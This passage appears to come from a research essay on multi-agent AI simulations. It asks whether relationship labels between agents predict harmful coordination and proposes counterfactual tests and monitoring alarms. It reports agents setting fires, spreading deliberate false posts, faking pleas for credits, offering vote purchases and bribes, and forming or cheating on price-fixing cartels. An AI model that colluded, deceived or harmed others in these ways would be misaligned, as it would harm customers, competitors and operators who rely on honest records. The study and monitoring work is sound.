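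Even complete logs record only what happened, but whether one agent relies on another depends on what it would have done if the other had not played its part. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test of this for simulated markets. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the random draws to come. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one period, then compare the other agent's next price in the two markets. For example, suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full.

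The test was developed because outcomes alone are misleading. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats, but prices can be high without that punishment. Tran and Yu trained small models to set prices against a rival that either copied the model's last price or kept undercutting it. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of model could earn about 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel. But models trained against the copying rival ignored price cuts, while those trained against the undercutting rival matched them in four of nine training runs.

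Researchers could run a version of this test on the town by copying the simulation shortly before one of Flora's fires and changing one thing in each copy. In one copy, Flora's fire would fail but her messages would still reach Mira. In another, the fire would go ahead without the messages. If Mira burned her own building in both copies, her decision probably did not depend on Flora. If she held back only when Flora's fire failed, she may have been copying what she saw. If she held back when the messages were missing, the messages mattered, and reading them should show whether they contained a plan.

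Each copy would need many repeats because even unaltered copies can give different answers. When Tran and Yu ran such copies side by side, models they hosted themselves gave identical answers in 94–98% of calls, compared with 23–45% for models accessed through OpenAI's commercial interface. Gemini's answers might vary as much as those of the OpenAI models.

Even if the two agents had made a joint plan, that would not show that their romance led to it. Allies without any attachment might have made the same plan, so the test would also have to cover pairs of ordinary colleagues who committed crimes in the same period.

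### Schemes between colleagues

The best-documented joint deception in Emergence World took place in the Claude world, the town that had no crimes. Anvil told Spark to "push the false claim as a public blog or billboard post" as part of a preregistered experiment on how residents would react to false information. Akkil and colleagues attribute eleven flagged actions to two such experiments.

Anvil and Spark had a plan and a division of labour. No published account describes either for Mira and Flora. Nothing suggests that Anvil and Spark were anything other than colleagues. It is less clear whether they did wrong, because the town had adopted constitutional articles that encouraged tests of this kind. Akkil and colleagues treat this as a question of definition. Still, the neighbours who read the posts received false information, as would an operator who relied on the town's public record.

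The 18 false pleas for credits in the Claude world were misconduct, but nothing in the published examples suggests that agents planned them together. They are also weak evidence that the Claude agents were the least honest. Claims about credit balances are easy to check against the records, so the researchers could determine whether each flagged claim in that world was false. In the Gemini world, 8 of the 16 flags concerned claims that no record could confirm or refute. The Grok agents had four verified deceptions in about four days of life, a daily rate close to the Claude agents' 18 in fifteen days.

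Agents often offered to trade favours but very rarely completed the trades. In the Grok world alone, they offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes to harm or pressure someone else five times. Across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues count two completed vote purchases and no completed bribes. Trades failed because the promised payment never arrived, the target voted the other way, or somebody returned the money.

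Even the two completed purchases are doubtful, because neither meets the researchers' rule as written, which requires an explicit offer, a transfer of credits and the promised vote. In the Grok world, Flora and Genome exchanged votes but no credits. In the mixed world, the recipient returned the credits and said that "the Signal is not for sale". An operator who investigated every offer in the Grok world would have checked about 25 to find one exchange of votes.

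The four flagged actions by Claude agents in the mixed world were also open offers of credits for a vote. So at least one of the two research partners, Kade and Lovely, offered to buy a vote, which no label in the database would have indicated.

### Price-fixing in simulated businesses

Agents that run simulated businesses have repeatedly fixed prices, even though no one cast them as lovers or outlaws. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the company Andon Labs has models manage a vending machine for a simulated year and scores them by their final bank balance. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

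Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena runs with three models. Claude Fable 5 proposed every price agreement. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same tendency, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to coordinate because it sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. After adjusting for email volume, it still wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

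In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered passing off an agreement as "market stabilization", so ignorance does not explain its conduct. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Despite colluding, it finished the arena behind both other models.

These agreements did not require loyalty either. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all of which paid $1.50 for a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller, and could profit from this only if the others kept to the agreement. That looks more like cheating competitors than joining them to exploit customers. According to Vending Times (2026), Opus 5 broke eleven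 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

Sol formed these alliances out of self-interest, and any competitor with a machine at the same location would have suited it as a partner. Every pair, including those that fixed prices, could accurately have been called rivals, so an alarm triggered by warm relationships would have missed the price fixing.

The score rewards profit in every game, but it doesn't always lead to collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models did not collude, though all deceived their suppliers. The arena part of that test had only four games. A model that formed cartels in a third of its games, as Opus 4.8 did in the company's other simulations, would form none in four games about 20% of the time.

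Experiments that change the instructions or the market give better evidence of what drives price-fixing:

- **Wording.** Fish and colleagues gave pricing agents one of two prompts. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which reuses them, describes one as a nudge toward tacit collusion and the other as a nudge toward competition. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents with the collusive wording wrote more about keeping prices up, and the others wrote more about undercutting.
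- **Incentive.** In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), software rewrote the agents' prompts to increase profit. Their collusion became more stable than under the default prompt and carried over to new markets.
- **Losses.** Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Coke*, found that financial pressure on agent-run businesses could change which harmful tools the agents chose and how often.
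- **Numbers.** In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profits raised prices 36% above the competitive level. Four raised them by 11% and five by only 3%.
- **Private talk.** *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports that every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on prices, with no suggestion in the prompt that they should.

High prices in pricing experiments don't always mean agents are working together. In Tran and Yu's tests, one small untrained model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned much less than it could have, because it misjudged the market. Only one of nine prompted models in the pricing game responded to a price cut strongly enough to count as punishing it.

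Tran and Yu also dispute Fish and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the agents' plans and price records, that agents kept prices high partly because they feared retaliation. Two firms' prices move together even when each only maximises its current profit, and a written plan need not match what drives the choice. In Tran and Yu's study, most of the agents that wrote about price wars never fought one. Text about a conspiracy is therefore weak evidence of one, as with the offers in the Grok world.

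None of these studies gave two sellers a shared past or an attachment, so they can't rule out that a relationship matters. They do show that agents can attempt joint misconduct without one. A simple addition to the arena would test whether a relationship changes their behavior. In half the games, two of the three sellers would read that they are old friends, and in the other half they would read an equally long passage about the weather. The relationship would matter if the friends formed more cartels with each other than the pairs who read about the weather, or broke fewer of them.

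### One couple in five towns

In the mixed world, the reported lovers were also the two worst offenders. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a randomly chosen pair would have had only a 1 in 45 chance of being the two worst offenders, which makes the romance look like a strong signal.

Much of that strength disappears once we account for which model each agent ran on. Gemini agents broke the rules at the highest rate in the single-model worlds, and three agents in the mixed world ran on Gemini. Three agents form three pairs, so an observer who suspected two Gemini agents but knew nothing of any romance would have had a one in three chance of naming the right pair. The odds would have been better if Anchor died early, as seems likely.

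Journalists wrote about Mira and Flora because of the fires, and would not have covered a couple that lived quietly. Akkil and colleagues did not publish how many agents chose "romantic partner", so nobody can say how often that label precedes harm.

Comparing the worlds doesn't show whether roles predict harmful coordination, because each world has a different set of models. The number of declared relationships doesn't predict crime either, since the Claude and mixed worlds had almost the same number and only one was free of crime. Which model an agent runs on is a strong alternative to any role as a predictor. Ko and Geiping's debates suggest why, since copies of each model repeatedly ended up in similar places without any declared relationship.

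It is also unclear whether the relationship came before the fires. Flora burned three buildings on the fourth day, but no published source says when the two were labelled partners. If they became partners afterwards, an observer could not have used the relationship to predict the fires, and the fires may have brought them together.

### A test on pairs

A better test would compare the same two agents before and after one of them chooses a label. Their models and assigned jobs stay the same, so neither can explain a change. But the town may become more violent for everyone, and partners may spend more time in places where crimes happen. The test therefore needs comparison pairs that have the same models and jobs and spend similar amounts of time in the same places, but never choose the label.

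The best comparison for Mira and Flora would be Mira and Flora in another run. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, so suitable pairs may already exist. Let $v$ be the number of violations against third parties per 100 actions. The change that goes with the label is

$$\Delta = (v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}})_{\text{labelled}} - (v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}})_{\text{comparison}}$$

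In an invented example, the labelled pair goes from 2 violations per 100 actions to 6, while the comparison pairs go from 2 to 5 over the same days. Then $\Delta = 4 - 3 = 1$, so three quarters of the apparent effect was a general rise in violations.

This would show whether labels predict harm, but measuring harmful coordination requires counting only the harmful acts that agents commit together. Before looking at the results, the researchers would have to decide what makes an act joint, such as an earlier message that names the target and gives each agent a task. The people who classify the acts should not see the labels, because knowing that two agents are a couple could lead them to read a plan into the agents' messages.

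A difference could still arise because agents choose the label after something between them has changed. Two agents about to start setting fires might declare a partnership first. The label could still serve as a warning, since it would come before the fires. To test whether the label itself contributes to harm, each time an agent chooses one, the software could decide at random, with equal odds, whether to save it. If the label isn't saved, the software would keep the relationship neutral in every later prompt and remove the agent's memory of having chosen it. If the two groups then committed the same amount of joint harm, deleting romantic labels from the software would not make a town safer.

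### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a label that predicts harm can produce mostly false alarms if the harm is rare. This table uses hypothetical figures for 2,000 pairs of agents, about as many as there would be in 44 towns of ten agents each, with 2% of pairs going on to coordinate harmfully.

| Hypothetical pairs | Later coordinated harm | No coordinated harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic label | 30 | 196 | 226 |
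| No dramatic label | 10 | 1,764 | 1,774 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful pairs that have the label, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of labelled pairs that turn out to be harmful, here 30 of 226, or 13%. Precision is low because harmless pairs greatly outnumber harmful ones. Only 10% of harmless pairs have the label, but they make up 196 of the 226 labelled pairs.

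If $b$ is the base rate of harm, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless pairs with a label, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With the same recall and $f$, a base rate of 20% would raise precision to 65%, so an alarm that works well in a violent town like the Gemini one could be nearly useless in an orderly office.

A precision of 13% may still be useful, depending on what an operator does with the label. An operator with time to read the messages of 226 pairs would find 30 harmful pairs by reading the labelled ones, but only four or five by choosing at random. But an operator who deleted or separated every labelled pair would disrupt 196 harmless relationships.

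The table also doesn't show which model ran each pair. Suppose one model ran 300 of the pairs, including all 226 with a dramatic label and all 40 that did harm. Within that model, 30 of the 226 labelled pairs did harm (13.3%), as did 10 of the 74 unlabelled pairs (13.5%). These totals match the table, but the label would not help predict harm once the model was known. The published results from Emergence World can't rule this out.

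### What the first week could have predicted

Akkil and colleagues are more hopeful about prediction. They report that the worlds diverged within the first week, that their final outcomes were essentially fixed by then, and that early warning looks feasible. Their daily counts partly support this. The automatic classifier ranked the five worlds in the same order on the third day as on the seventh, with Grok highest, then Gemini, the mixed world, GPT-5-mini and Claude. Gemini and the mixed world were still well above Claude at the end.

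In two of the worlds, though, a week of data leaves hardly anything to predict, because all the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents died within seven days.

In the other three worlds, important events came later. All 29 of the classifier's flags in the Claude world, including those for the planned deceptions, came after the ninth day, so an alarm based on the first week would not have gone off. In the mixed world, 162 of the 600 flags fell on day 11, 8 April. The flags overstate the number of crimes, but they suggest that much of the trouble came after the first week.

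Akkil and colleagues report that each configuration ended in the same general way in every run. If so, anyone who knew which model ran the town could have predicted the outcome before the first day. Observing the town for a week improves the prediction only if runs with the same models end differently, or if it helps identify which agents will cause the harm.

The second possibility is the one that matters for lovers and accomplices, and repeated runs of the mixed world could test it. Researchers could build an alarm for harmful pairs from some of the runs and try it on the others. The first version would use only each agent's model, assigned job and violations so far, and the second would add the relationship labels. A third could add explicit offers and plans, since these are closer to the harmful act than a declaration of love, even if most are never carried out. If the labels did not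 help to identify harmful pairs in the other runs, an operator would do better to monitor agents that had already committed violations such as arson.
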